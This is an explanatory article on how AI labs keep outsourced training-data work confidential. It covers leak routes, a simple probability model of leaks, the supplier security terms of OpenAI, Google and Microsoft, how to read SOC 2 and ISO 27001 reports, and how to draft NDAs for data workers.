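# Confidentiality controls over outsourced AI training data work

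## What labs hand to data vendors and how it can leak

Confidentiality controls over outsourced AI training data work are the contracts, working arrangements and technical restrictions that keep the making of training data secret. A lab (a company that trains frontier AI models) buys much of this data from data vendors, which recruit and manage people to write, rate and correct it. Some of these data workers are employees of the vendor, and many are independent contractors. Thousands of people outside the lab need to understand what it is trying to teach its model, and the lab wants to keep that secret from everyone else.

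Labs need people for part of the process of training language models. A model first learns from a mass of raw text. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, describes the next steps. People write or label examples of good answers, then rank the model's own answers, and further training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, describes the work it buys in similar terms. In a statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), it says that workers on outside platforms pick preferred outputs, evaluate outputs against a range of criteria, and attack the model to find safety weaknesses.

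### From lab to vendor to worker

In a project called Stagecraft, for example, OpenAI uses about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers through a vendor, the startup Handshake AI, Digital Today reported in April, citing Business Insider. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), the project aims to teach ChatGPT how professionals work in hundreds of occupations, including soil science and commercial flying.

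OpenAI has to tell Handshake which occupations it wants and what a usable task looks like. Workers get guidelines, which are written instructions defining a good answer or label for a project. Under Stagecraft's guidelines, each freelancer invents a "job persona" from their own industry and writes a prompt as if asking a colleague for real work, including the context, reference material and expected deliverables. Handshake reviews the work twice, then OpenAI reviews it. Everyone involved therefore sees the guidelines. A freelancer also sees their own tasks, a reviewer sees many people's tasks, and the vendor can see the whole dataset.

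In other projects, labs share user data as well as instructions. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique generated replies. They work from instruction guides, a task dashboard and Slack channels. The dashboard leaves out usernames, but it sometimes shows a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person may live. OpenAI first filters the conversations for personal details, but acknowledges that the filter misses some.

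The chain can also have more than three links. Scale AI, a large vendor, recruited through a subsidiary called Remotasks, and Privacy International notes that workers in Kenya did not know the two were connected.

### What a rival could learn

Guidelines are the most obvious material for a competitor to want, and their specific instructions are the most useful part because they show what a lab thinks is wrong with its model. Much of the rest is generic. One Project Lily guide asks for replies that are helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm", which would tell a competitor almost nothing. According to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, files from the vendor Surge AI showed that its Anthropic project aimed to make the model sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately. A spreadsheet from the same project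 named more than 120 websites that workers could use, and others, including Reddit and The New York Times, that they could not (infoDOCKET, 2025).

Anthropic said that it had not known the spreadsheet existed and that Surge had made it without Anthropic's involvement. Labs are therefore exposed through sensitive material that vendors write themselves, as well as through the files labs send them.

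Even researchers who publish their results withhold this kind of document. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a test for coding agents, omits the full manual its expert annotators used because, according to the paper, the manual contains proprietary procedures, access-control details and private benchmark templates.

Prompts show which abilities a lab is paying for. A single Stagecraft prompt about crop rotation reveals little, but a few hundred across many occupations would show the lab's product plans. Scoring rubrics are probably more valuable per page. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, an excerpt from a magazine feature, describes hundreds of people writing prompts, the chatbot's ideal response to each, and a detailed checklist of criteria for that response. A competitor who obtained all three could train on them almost unchanged without paying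 the experts, but could only use the guidelines to commission the same work.

Model outputs reveal how good a model is and where it fails, which matters most when the model is not yet public. If workers can also enter their own questions into an unreleased model, they can test abilities outside the project's scope. The existence of the project also hints at a release. Adversarial testing adds a list of successful attacks, which is useful to people other than rivals.

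If real user conversations leak, a competitor could learn what customers use the product for, but users have the most to lose because they may have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else.

### Three ways to organise the work

How well a vendor can protect this material depends on how it organises its workers. On an open crowd platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients post small tasks and anyone who qualifies can take them. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) describes dispersed workers doing fragmented tasks online from home, managed mostly by algorithms. Each fragment reveals little, but the vendor barely knows who sees it. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues argue in *Where does AI come from?* (2025) that such platforms are hard to monitor because they are large and anonymous, and that companies, especially those building proprietary AI, are reluctant to use them because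 of concerns about confidential data and intellectual property. Clickworker and Appen began as self-service marketplaces but, in response to demand, now also hire, train and supervise groups of workers for particular projects.

In a managed office, the vendor, often a business process outsourcing company (a firm that runs part of another company's operations under contract), puts workers on a payroll and under human supervisors. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with managers and engineers elsewhere. The firms they describe supply the computers and offer clients non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid a person or firm to reveal defined information. An employer that owns the computers and runs the office can restrict what the computers do and see who is in the room. The lab also has some control. Tighanimine,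 Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, note that clients of outsourcing firms control the specifications and how the firms carry them out. They also list confidentiality among the factors that decide whether a company outsources data work at all.

Expert marketplaces are newer. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) compares Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing to Uber. They recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, sometimes at hundreds of dollars an hour. The vendor has screened these experts and knows their names and professions, which is more than a crowd platform can usually offer. But the experts are freelancers who typically work from home, and many have other clients. The vendor controls them largely through a contract and the power to remove them from a project. This is a problem for labs because the prompts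 and rubrics used in expert work are the ones most worth stealing. A lab that wants a practising cardiologist for six hours a week will struggle to get one to work in a supervised office.

### Five leak routes

A leak here means any disclosure outside the permitted group, deliberate or not. Five routes cover most of the ways it can happen:

1. **A worker talks or copies.** Cox's account of Project Lily rests on internal documents and a person who works on the prompts. Copying can also be careless. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI contractors keep losing their jobs for using AI on their tasks. Vendors forbid this to protect the quality of the data, but a worker who pastes a task into an outside chatbot has also sent it to another company's servers.
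2. **A file is shared too widely.** Nobody needs bad intentions here, only a link that opens for anyone who has it. Scale AI's client documents became readable to outsiders this way in 2025.
3. **An outsider breaks in.** Mercor confirmed a breach in April 2026 after attackers planted malicious code in a software library it used, as Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reported.
4. **The client is guessed from the work.** Vendors often hide the lab behind a codename, and nobody told one worker in the Briefly excerpt, Katya, whose AI she was training. The tasks can still give the lab away, for instance when a model's replies have a familiar style.
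5. **A worker carries knowledge to another client.** One contractor told Cox of having trained models for various AI companies. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and it hopes to add Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The worker may take no file at all and simply remember how the last project did things.

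### Why imperfect controls still count in law

No control closes any of these routes completely, but US law gives labs a reason to maintain controls anyway. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) (18 U.S.C. 1839) sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. A rubric's quality is plausibly enough to meet the second condition, but the first depends on what the owner did before any leak.

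One leak does not by itself end trade secret protection. According to the comment on the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for criminal trials, prosecutors must prove that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret, but need not prove that nobody ever disclosed it. A lab that took no precautions may therefore never have had trade secret protection.

The statute's definition of misappropriation clearly covers a worker who passes on guidelines while knowing of a duty to keep them secret. An NDA is the usual way to create that duty and prove the worker knew of it. The definitions are harder to apply to what workers remember. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but skills developed on the job cannot. A lawyer who moves to a rival's project may therefore use an improved ability to spot bad legal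 reasoning, but not the 40-item checklist that helped develop it. In practice the skill and the memorised checklist are hard to tell apart, and a rival would rarely need the checklist word for word.

A compilation of public facts can also qualify as a trade secret, so a list of websites can qualify even if every site on it is public. But if the vendor left the list open on the internet, the owner would struggle to argue that it took reasonable measures to keep the list secret. A lab might first have to prove that it owned the list, which is not obvious when the vendor wrote it and the lab didn't know it existed.

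The statute also allows reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a competitor who infers a released model's guidelines by studying the model has done nothing improper. Some of these secrets will therefore not last long whatever the lab does, and the controls mostly protect them before release.

### Why the size of the workforce matters

In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans*, Josh Dzieza, a journalist who had talked with dozens of data workers, said that the work lets people see labs' training methods up close and requires so many people that leaks are hard to police.

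If each of the *n* workers on a project independently has a small chance *p* of leaking something, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 workers (the low end of the Stagecraft estimate) and a 0.1% chance each, that comes to 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The 0.1% is illustrative, as nobody has published a measured rate.

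| Workers on the project | Chance of at least one leak if each has a 0.1% chance | Same, if each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 26% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The bottom row is realistic, since an internal document that Cox obtained puts some OpenAI projects at more than ten thousand contractors. Making every worker ten times less likely to leak reduces the risk about as much as cutting the workforce to a tenth. To hold the risk at 5% with 3,000 people, each person's chance of leaking would have to be about 1 in 58,000, which a contract or a training video seems unlikely to achieve. For a project of this size, it seems wiser to assume that someone will leak and to ask how much any one person could give away.

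The relevant *n* is everyone employed over the whole period, which can be far more than the headcount on a given day. Wang and colleagues found that annotators' contracts in India lasted 12 to 18 months on average. An office that keeps 500 positions filled for three years, with an average stay of 15 months, employs roughly 1,700 people in that time. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak rises from 39% with 500 people to 82% with 1,700.

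The weakest assumption is independence, which means that one worker's leaking doesn't change the chance that another will. Workers share Slack channels, pay cuts and grievances, and a journalist's public appeal for sources reaches all of them at once. Suppose that on nine projects in ten nobody would ever leak, and that on the tenth some grievance gives every worker a 1% chance of leaking. The average is still 0.1% per worker, but the chance of any leak on a 3,000-person project drops from 95% to about 10%. If the project is one with the grievance, the lab should expect around 30 leaks. So the 95% could be much too high even if the 0.1% were exactly right, and a vendor that treats its workers badly may be running a risk that the simple formula does not capture.

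The formula also covers only what individual workers do. A single open folder or stolen password can expose everything the vendor has stored, no matter how many people produced it.

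## Setting security terms and checking certificates

The vendor manages the folders and issues the passwords, so a lab that wants access restricted has to require this in a contract and then check that the vendor complies. Usually a master agreement sets the general duties and a statement of work describes the project. The lab's standard security terms also apply, and the vendor binds its workers to matching duties, mostly through NDAs.

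Some labs publish their standard terms. Individual contracts are private and can differ from them, so the published terms are only a guide to what a given vendor signed.

### What the published terms require

The broadest set of terms is OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), which binds any company that supplies OpenAI with goods, services or software. A year later, OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) set stricter terms for subcontractors that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf. The stricter terms never mention data labelling, and much of the text concerns the data of OpenAI's customers, so they may be meant mainly for consultancies that install OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether they bind a data vendor such as Handshake, but they show what OpenAI asks for when it wants more than the baseline.

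Google's *Information Protection Addendum* (2024) covers all kinds of suppliers. Microsoft (2026), which also trains its own models, has a list of 63 requirements that it last revised in March.

| | OpenAI, all suppliers | OpenAI, professional services | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a leaver's account | One business day | One business day, plus notice within two hours if OpenAI or its customer manages the account | "Promptly" | 48 hours |
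| Devices | Centrally managed and encrypted | Company-managed only, unless OpenAI approves otherwise; remote wipe | Encryption on portable devices; Google's own rules on Google equipment | Full-disk encryption; Microsoft manages any device used with a Microsoft login |
| Staff screening | Background and identity checks | Stricter identity check; criminal records for seven years | Background checks | Voice, face and address must match from interview to first day |
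| Subcontractors | Same safeguards, by written contract | OpenAI's written approval first | Google's written approval first | Notice to Microsoft first |
| Logs | One year for intrusion detection | One year for security logs | 90 days, including who read what | 90 days for network changes |
| End of contract | Delete or return; backups go later | Keep for seven years by default, then destroy | Return personal data, delete the rest, certify on request | Return or destroy, with a signed certificate of destruction |
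| Audit | On reasonable notice, until a year after the contract ends | Same | At most once a year; an outside report may substitute | Yearly self-attestation, plus outside assessment for riskier work |
| Notice of an incident | 48 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | No fixed number of hours |

The deadlines in the last row are less comparable than they look, because the clocks start at different moments. Suppose a vendor discovers on Monday morning that a folder of guidelines has been open to the public, and doesn't yet know whether anyone found it. OpenAI's clock starts when an incident is suspected, so the vendor has until Wednesday morning. Google's 72 hours start only once an incident is actual or the vendor has a "reasonable degree of certainty", so the vendor could first spend a week going through access records. Microsoft's deadline is the earliest of the contract's deadline, the deadline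 in privacy law, and as soon as possible.

A bigger gap concerns which documents count as confidential. OpenAI protects information that the supplier has "received or collected" from OpenAI or on its behalf. A spreadsheet that a vendor creates on its own initiative, like Surge's list of websites for its Anthropic project, fits that wording poorly. OpenAI closed the gap in its professional services terms by adding information that the subcontractor "generates". Google protects confidential information if the parties mark it or the agreement defines it as such, so guidelines that a vendor writes itself could go unprotected if neither happens. Microsoft's definition covers any information whose compromise could cause it significant financial or reputational harm. For data work, the simplest fix is probably a line in the statement of work that makes every project document confidential, whoever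 wrote it.

Most of these terms are written for people working in an office and are harder to apply to freelancers. OpenAI counts contractors and contingent workers as supplier personnel, so the vendor must screen every freelancer on a project like Stagecraft before they see OpenAI's data. The vendor must also centrally manage hardware that processes the data. When thousands of people work at home on their own laptops, the vendor has to take control of those laptops or keep the data off them, for instance by streaming a virtual desktop.

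The professional services terms would be even harder to meet. OpenAI wants a staffing plan that names everyone with access 15 days before work starts, and an update within 24 hours of any change. If a project has 3,500 freelancers who stay six months on average, about 19 leave and 19 join every day. Software could keep the plan current, but identity checks are a bigger obstacle. OpenAI asks for the highest of three levels in a US government standard, which requires a trained person to supervise each check. OpenAI also bars people on the plan from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless it agrees in writing, which could rule out many marketplace experts.

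Microsoft has the most unusual screening rules. The supplier must confirm by voice and appearance that the person who turns up to work is the person it interviewed. The worker's address must match their bank details and the address where any equipment is sent. Before starting, the worker must also meet their main contact at Microsoft, with whoever hired them present. Microsoft gives no reason, but the checks are evidently meant to catch people who send someone else to the interview.

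Logs matter most after a leak, when the lab wants to know who opened a document. Google's terms are more exact than OpenAI's. Google requires the supplier to record each user's name, the time, the action and the file, and counts reading as an action. OpenAI asks for audit records in general terms and is specific mainly about administrators' privileged actions, which don't include an annotator opening the guidelines. But Google's minimum retention period is only 90 days, so if a magazine prints extracts from a rubric four months after someone copied it, the useful entries may be gone.

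Under its professional services terms, OpenAI has subcontractors keep confidential data for seven years unless the contract or a data handling plan provides otherwise. There may be a good record-keeping reason for this, but it gives an intruder seven years to find a guideline on a vendor's server. A separate data processing addendum from OpenAI (2023) instead requires a supplier to return or permanently destroy all copies, and certify that it has, on OpenAI's request or when the contract ends. A lab that uses both documents with one vendor should decide which retention rule it wants.

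Audit rights also have gaps. Google reserves the right to audit each year how a supplier protects personal information, but most guidelines contain no such information. For those, Google would have to rely on a broader clause that lets it ask for evidence about any protected information. None of the published terms requires the lab to carry out an inspection.

After a breach, the vendor must not reveal whose data it lost. Google forbids statements that refer to it, even indirectly, without permission. OpenAI lets a supplier tell another customer about a breach of that customer's own data, as long as nothing in the notice would identify OpenAI. Each lab's clause makes sense on its own, but together they mean that labs sharing a vendor are each told about their own loss and may have to learn the full extent of the incident from the press.

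### When Google's extra terms apply

Google has a second, stricter set of terms for outsourced work. It applies only if the supplier's staff have access to protected information on Google's own systems or devices, and at least 15 of them work for Google from the supplier's own site.

A supplier that meets both must do the work in a "clean room", an enclosed area separate from all other work, including other Google projects. The room needs guards around the clock, cameras and door alarms, and nobody may bring in a phone, a bag or paper. Google may inspect at random and scan the supplier's network addresses as often as weekly. Each worker has to agree to the supplier's confidentiality agreement again every year. If an incident is the supplier's fault, the supplier pays for the investigation. If its failures give Google grounds to end the contract, it also pays to move the work elsewhere.

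An office of 200 annotators who log in to Google's tools meets both conditions. If the same 200 people work on the vendor's own annotation platform, they meet only the second. And 400 doctors who use Google's tools from home meet only the first, since none of them is at the vendor's site. (A vendor with ten people in each of two offices is a harder case, because the wording is "Your work location".)

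The threshold is reasonable for a clean room, which can't be built in the homes of 400 remote workers. But it gives the strictest protection to office annotation, while the more valuable expert prompts and rubrics often fall under the general terms alone. In an earlier version, Google applied the outsourcing terms to business processes performed at any facility that it did not both own and operate. A lab that hires experts through a marketplace can't count on a standard attachment and has to write substitutes for the clean room into the statement of work.

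### Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta

Microsoft enforces its terms more bluntly, through its purchasing software. According to its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), the software checks that a supplier's status is "Green" before an engagement can go ahead. A supplier that misses the 90-day deadline for its yearly attestation turns "Red" and gets no new orders for work the programme covers. New suppliers can't start work until they have finished the SSPA process, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* overview page. This is probably more effective than an audit clause, because it applies without anyone deciding to use it.

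A green status can mean very little, however, because a supplier that handles ordinary confidential data at its own site, without subcontractors, can attest to its own compliance. Microsoft requires outside assurance if the data is "highly confidential", which includes information about developing or testing its products, or if the supplier uses subcontractors, which include freelancers. A vendor whose freelancers write training data for a Microsoft model should therefore need outside assurance on both grounds. But suppliers that do all their work inside Microsoft's network or a customer's can attest for themselves, whatever the data. Suppliers also choose their own risk profile, although Microsoft's business groups can only give them work that matches it.

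Anthropic publishes general contracts for companies that supply it with services (*Inbound Services Agreement*, 2024) and for individual consultants (*Independent Contractor Agreement*, 2026). Both leave the description of the work to a statement of work, so an outsider would have to look there for anything specific to a data project. Meta is harder to compare because its *Data Security Requirements* are for developers whose apps use data from its platforms, and a public equivalent for its suppliers, if one exists, isn't easy to find.

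### What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates test

Labs rely on outside auditors for much of the checking. OpenAI requires an independent review at least once a year and gives a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 audit as examples. Google may accept such a report in place of its own audit if it is less than 12 months old and an officer of the supplier certifies that nothing important has changed.

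A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a firm's security controls. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue one, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The vendor describes its system and controls, and the accountant tests whether the description is fair and the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. The criteria come in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report must cover security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others.

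A vendor whose selling point is secrecy can hold a valid SOC 2 report that leaves out the confidentiality category. The security category covers who can get into the system, and the confidentiality category adds whether the firm identifies its confidential information and destroys it when it should. OpenAI's published terms don't specify which categories a report must include, so whoever negotiates the contract should specify them.

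A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly between three months and a year. For example, a vendor may have a rule that a departing worker's account must close within one business day. For Type I, the accountant reads the procedure and confirms that it is in place. For Type II, the accountant also samples people who left during the period and compares each person's leaving date with the date their account closed. Vendors can get a Type I report quickly, and it is reasonable to accept one from a new firm for a few months, but it contains no evidence that anyone follows the procedure.

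ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A firm that wants the certificate has to assess its risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. The standard's annex lists 93 possible controls, and the firm records which ones it applies and why it omits the rest in a Statement of Applicability. The International Organization for Standardization writes the standard, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates, and a national accreditation body should supervise them. A certificate lasts three years, with a lighter surveillance audit each year in between.

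An ISO 27001 certificate gives the scope and dates but no test results, so a Type II report is much more useful for finding out whether a particular control worked last year. Even so, Microsoft accepts the certificate in place of its entire security section, which has 18 requirements. That section includes the rule about matching a worker's face and voice, the one check designed to catch impostors. ISO 27001 has only a general control on screening staff, so a vendor with a certificate may be able to skip the face and voice check.

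### How to read a report

The first thing to check is the system description, because the accountant's opinion applies only to that system. The second is the period the report covers. A lab that reads a report in December 2026 for a period ending in March has no evidence for the last eight months, during which a data vendor may have taken on thousands of people. Vendors often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing material has changed, but the vendor writes that letter itself and the accountant does not test it.

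The accountant's opinion in a SOC 2 report can be unqualified, meaning that the controls met the criteria in all material respects, or qualified, meaning that they did except in some stated way. Microsoft accepts a SOC 2 report only if it has no qualifications. That is a sensible filter, but an unqualified report can still list failed tests, which accountants call exceptions, in the tables of results further back. For example, the accountant might find that two of 25 sampled leavers kept their access for a month. That may not be enough to change the opinion, but a lab with unreleased model outputs on the platform would want to know about it.

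Finding no exceptions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a vendor fails to close 5% of leavers' accounts on time, and the accountant checks 25 leavers at random. The chance of finding no failures is 0.95^25, or about 28%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample of 25 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 11%. A 5% failure rate is tolerable at a company with 40 staff, but at a vendor that loses 3,000 freelancers in a year, it means 150 people could still open the guidelines after their project ended.

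Under what accountants call the carve-out method, a report can legitimately name a subcontractor that the system depends on but exclude that company's controls from testing. This is normal for the big cloud hosts, which have reports of their own. With a data vendor, the carve-outs to worry about are smaller firms that see the work, such as a contractor that runs an annotation office in another country. Related companies also need checking. A vendor that recruits through a subsidiary, as Scale did through Remotasks, could obtain a clean report that covers only the parent.

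Last, most reports list "complementary user entity controls", which are things the client has to do for the vendor's controls to work. A typical one is telling the vendor when a member of the client's staff no longer needs an account. The lab can easily miss these because they appear in a document about the vendor's security.

### A clean report that leaves out the guidelines

Suppose a vendor sends a lab its SOC 2 Type II report covering all of 2025, with an unqualified opinion and no exceptions. The system description covers "the annotation platform", meaning the web application where workers get their tasks, its database and the staff who run it.

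The vendor's project managers change the guidelines most days, so they keep them elsewhere, in an online document service, and post the links in a chat channel. Anyone with a link can open the document.

| Where project material sits | Does the report cover it? | What the lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers on the annotation platform | Yes, for 12 months | Read the test results |
| The cloud host under the platform | Carved out | Get the host's own report |
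| Guidelines in the document service | No | Require named log-ins; put the service in scope for the next report |
| Workers' questions in the chat channel | No | Same |
| Freelancers' own laptops | No | Require managed devices or a virtual desktop |
| Accounts of the lab's own reviewers | Partly; the lab must report its leavers | Make someone responsible for it |

The report is valid and the accountant did nothing wrong, because nobody asked for an opinion on the document service. The lab will notice the omission only if it traces one guideline from its own staff to a worker's screen and checks whether the system description covers each step.

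Bringing the service into scope may not produce new evidence for a year. In the meantime, someone at the lab can check whether a guideline link opens in a browser that isn't logged in to any account. This test takes a minute and would have caught the sort of sharing that exposed Scale AI's client documents.

Microsoft has evidently run into a version of this problem. In its guide, it asks software suppliers, "Please do not submit a datacenter certification," and requires a certificate for the service in the contract. A datacentre's certificate is also genuine, but it covers only the building where the software runs.

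### The Delve affair

The advice above about scope and exceptions assumes that the auditor really did the tests. In March 2026 an anonymous Substack post accused Delve Technologies, which handles security compliance for other firms, of facilitating "fake compliance" and arranging sham audits. Delve denied the claims on its blog. If the claims are true, that advice doesn't help, because a fabricated report can describe the right scope and list no exceptions.

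The accusation is relevant to the data vendors because Delve had handled certification for Berrie AI, which makes LiteLLM, the software library through which attackers got into Mercor. In one of the lawsuits over that breach, which names Mercor, Berrie and Delve, the plaintiff alleges that a whistleblower exposed misconduct at Delve. Delve disputes the underlying claims.

The lawsuit alleges that Berrie's certificates were fake, not Mercor's. A lab that hired Mercor would have relied on whatever reports Mercor itself held, and a false certificate for Berrie would not make those reports false.

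Honest certificates might not have prevented the breach either. A real audit of Berrie might have found weaknesses in how it released its code, and fixing them might have stopped the attackers. But an auditor tests only a sample of controls and doesn't promise that nobody will get in. Mercor's engineers may well never have looked at Berrie's certificates, since people seldom ask for an audit report before installing a free library. A vendor's SOC 2 report probably wouldn't list such a library either, because carve-outs apply to companies that run a service for the vendor. OpenAI requires suppliers to scan the components of the software they provide to it, but those scanners mostly look for known flaws and could easily miss malicious code planted that morning.

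Labs can still make a sham audit harder to pass off by checking whether the accounting firm is licensed and whether an accreditation body recognises the certification body. Microsoft limits who may assess its suppliers to people with recognised professional affiliations or qualifications, and offers a list of preferred assessors. However, the supplier pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Microsoft also requires the supplier to fix every problem before the assessor's letter is submitted. This gets problems fixed, but the letter doesn't record them, so a lab might learn more from a report that lists the problems the assessor found.

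The text of the tests is worth reading for the same reason. A description of real tests includes the vendor's systems and the number of records the accountant examined. If the page could describe any company, the lab has reason to call whoever signed it. A lab can also ask the vendor for evidence directly. OpenAI is entitled to a supplier's audit logs on request, and a list of the workers who left last month, with the times their accounts were closed, would be difficult to fake at short notice.

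## Writing non-disclosure agreements for data workers

The NDA a data worker signs needs to match what the vendor promised the lab. Otherwise the worker will be free to reveal some information that the vendor must protect.

Scale AI's *Master Software and Services Agreement* (2022), a standard customer contract that Scale has since replaced, requires Scale to use reasonable care and to give the customer's confidential information only to people who need it. Scale must also ensure that those people, including independent contractors, have agreed to terms as protective as its own. Large labs probably negotiated their own versions, but this structure is common.

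### Who can sue whom

Suppose a freelancer posts a lab's scoring rubric on a public forum. The lab has no contract with the freelancer, so it normally can't sue under the NDA. It can sue the vendor, and the vendor can sue the freelancer. If the rubric is a trade secret that the lab owns, the lab can also sue the freelancer under trade secret law, which doesn't require a contract.

| Who sues | Whom | On what basis | Main obstacle |
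|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Vendor | Master agreement | Cap on liability; arbitration |
| Vendor | Worker | NDA | The worker may have little money or live abroad |
| Lab | Worker | Trade secret law | The lab must prove that it owned a secret and took reasonable measures to protect it |
| Lab | Worker | NDA, if the lab signed it or the NDA lets the client enforce it | Signing reveals who the client is |
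| Lab | Rival that used the rubric | Trade secret law | The lab must show that the rival knew, or should have known, where it came from |

Federal prosecutors can also charge someone with stealing a trade secret, which carries up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter. But they have to prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner, which rules out most careless leaks.

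A lab can get its own contract claim against workers by signing an agreement with them directly. Apple's *Confidentiality and Intellectual Property Agreement* (2026) does this for contingent workers in the US, including a supplier's employees and contractors. Workers must click to agree before they can start the assignment. A lab that uses a codename to hide its identity from workers can't do this, but it can ask the vendor to write into its NDA that "the client for each project" may enforce it. US courts generally accept a beneficiary that the contract describes but doesn't name.

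The vendor is usually the only party with enough money to pay for a serious leak, so the limits on its liability matter more than anything in the workers' NDAs. Scale AI capped its total liability at what the customer had paid or owed for the previous six months. A lab that had spent $400,000 on a pilot when the rubric leaked could recover at most $400,000, even if replacing the work cost several million. The contract also barred claims for indirect losses, except for breaches of confidentiality, but the cap still applied to those breaches.

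Two other terms in the same contract would worry a lab. One let Scale use the customer's materials to improve its own products, and the other let it put the customer's name and logo in its marketing. The confidentiality clause didn't prevent the first, because it only forbade uses that the contract didn't permit elsewhere. The lab would have to strike out both terms.

### Two NDAs from Sama

Finding out what workers sign is harder. Tighanimine and colleagues used European privacy law to obtain two NDAs from Sama, a data annotation company based in San Francisco. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. Five workers in Kenya and Nigeria requested their data from the outsourcing companies that had employed them. Three wrote to Teleperformance, which is based in Paris, and two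 to Sama, which has an office in the Netherlands.

Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied and the GDPR didn't. The workers, with help from the campaign group PersonalData.IO, kept asking from November 2024 to March 2025, and each company eventually handed over part of what it held. Teleperformance gave one worker a broken link to its request form. It also directed all three Teleperformance workers to a payslip site, where two no longer had a login and the third couldn't download anything. Four of the five workers received a contract or appointment letter, and only the two from Sama received their NDAs. One NDA was missing the page with clauses 4 to 11, which Sama supplied after a second request.

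Clause 1 defines confidential information to include employee information and anything related to the company's operations, which could cover a worker's own hours, tasks and performance targets. Clause 6 extends the duty of confidentiality for five years after the contract ends. Clause 7 lets the company seek court orders against the worker as well as money. The study concludes that the NDAs serve more as "instruments of labour control" than as protection for business secrets.

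The study acknowledges that its sample is very small and describes the work as a proof of concept. Both Sama workers were content moderators, who screen posts for online platforms, so people who write or rate training data may have signed different agreements. The workers were also co-researchers, and five of the seven authors belong to a moderators' union. However, the documents came from Sama, and the clauses are broad under any interpretation.

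Clause 7 is the least unusual of the three, since commercial NDAs often mention court orders. But because the NDA defines confidential information so broadly, Sama could in principle ask a judge to stop a former moderator from telling a union organiser how long the shifts were. The study doesn't report that Sama ever did so.

The most damaging finding for a lab may be that Sama didn't give the workers copies of their NDAs when it hired them. Workers can't reliably follow an agreement they can't reread. The two NDAs also named different companies, Samasource Kenya Limited and Samasource Kenya Private Limited, although the workers were at the same location. If Sama sued, it might first have to explain which company the workers had made the agreement with.

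No court or regulator ruled on whether the GDPR applied, so another vendor could still refuse. Even so, a lab should keep client names and project details out of the NDA, because a worker may one day obtain and publish it.

### Drafting the main clauses

A definition of confidential information should let a worker at home tell whether they can discuss the document they have open. Scale AI and Apple both rely partly on what a reasonable person would consider confidential. That test works for an engineer who knows what the information is for, but Privacy International's *Data labellers build AI in secret*, which summarises a 2023 investigation by The Verge, describes workers sworn to secrecy about tasks whose purpose they didn't know. A list of confidential materials is much more useful to them. It should include guidelines, prompts, model answers, rubrics, model outputs and user conversations,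 and cover what workers write as well as what they receive.

Most NDAs exclude information that is already public or that the recipient already knew. Scale AI also excluded information that someone else lawfully supplied or that the recipient developed independently. Leaks by other people are harder to handle. Under Scale's wording, information stopped being confidential once it became public through no fault of the recipient, whereas Apple's terms keep it confidential if anyone's breach made it public. If a newspaper prints a leaked rubric, a worker under Apple's terms who had nothing to do with the leak may be unable to discuss the article. It would be enough to deny the exception for public information only to the person who leaked it.

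Apple leaves workers free to use their general skills and experience, and to join a competitor after the assignment. A data worker's NDA needs the same exception.

How long the duty should last is harder to decide. Apple's lasts until the information lawfully becomes public, and Scale's had no end date. If a vendor owed a lab an indefinite duty but signed workers for only five years, as Sama did, workers could publish in year six what the vendor still had to protect. A fixed end date can also weaken a trade secret claim, because some US courts have treated information as no longer secret once the NDA covering it expired. But many guidelines are probably out of date within months, and a permanent duty that covers everything is hard to take seriously. Two years might be enough for ordinary project documents. The few documents a lab would go to court over could stay covered for as long as they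 are secret, and user conversations could stay covered permanently.

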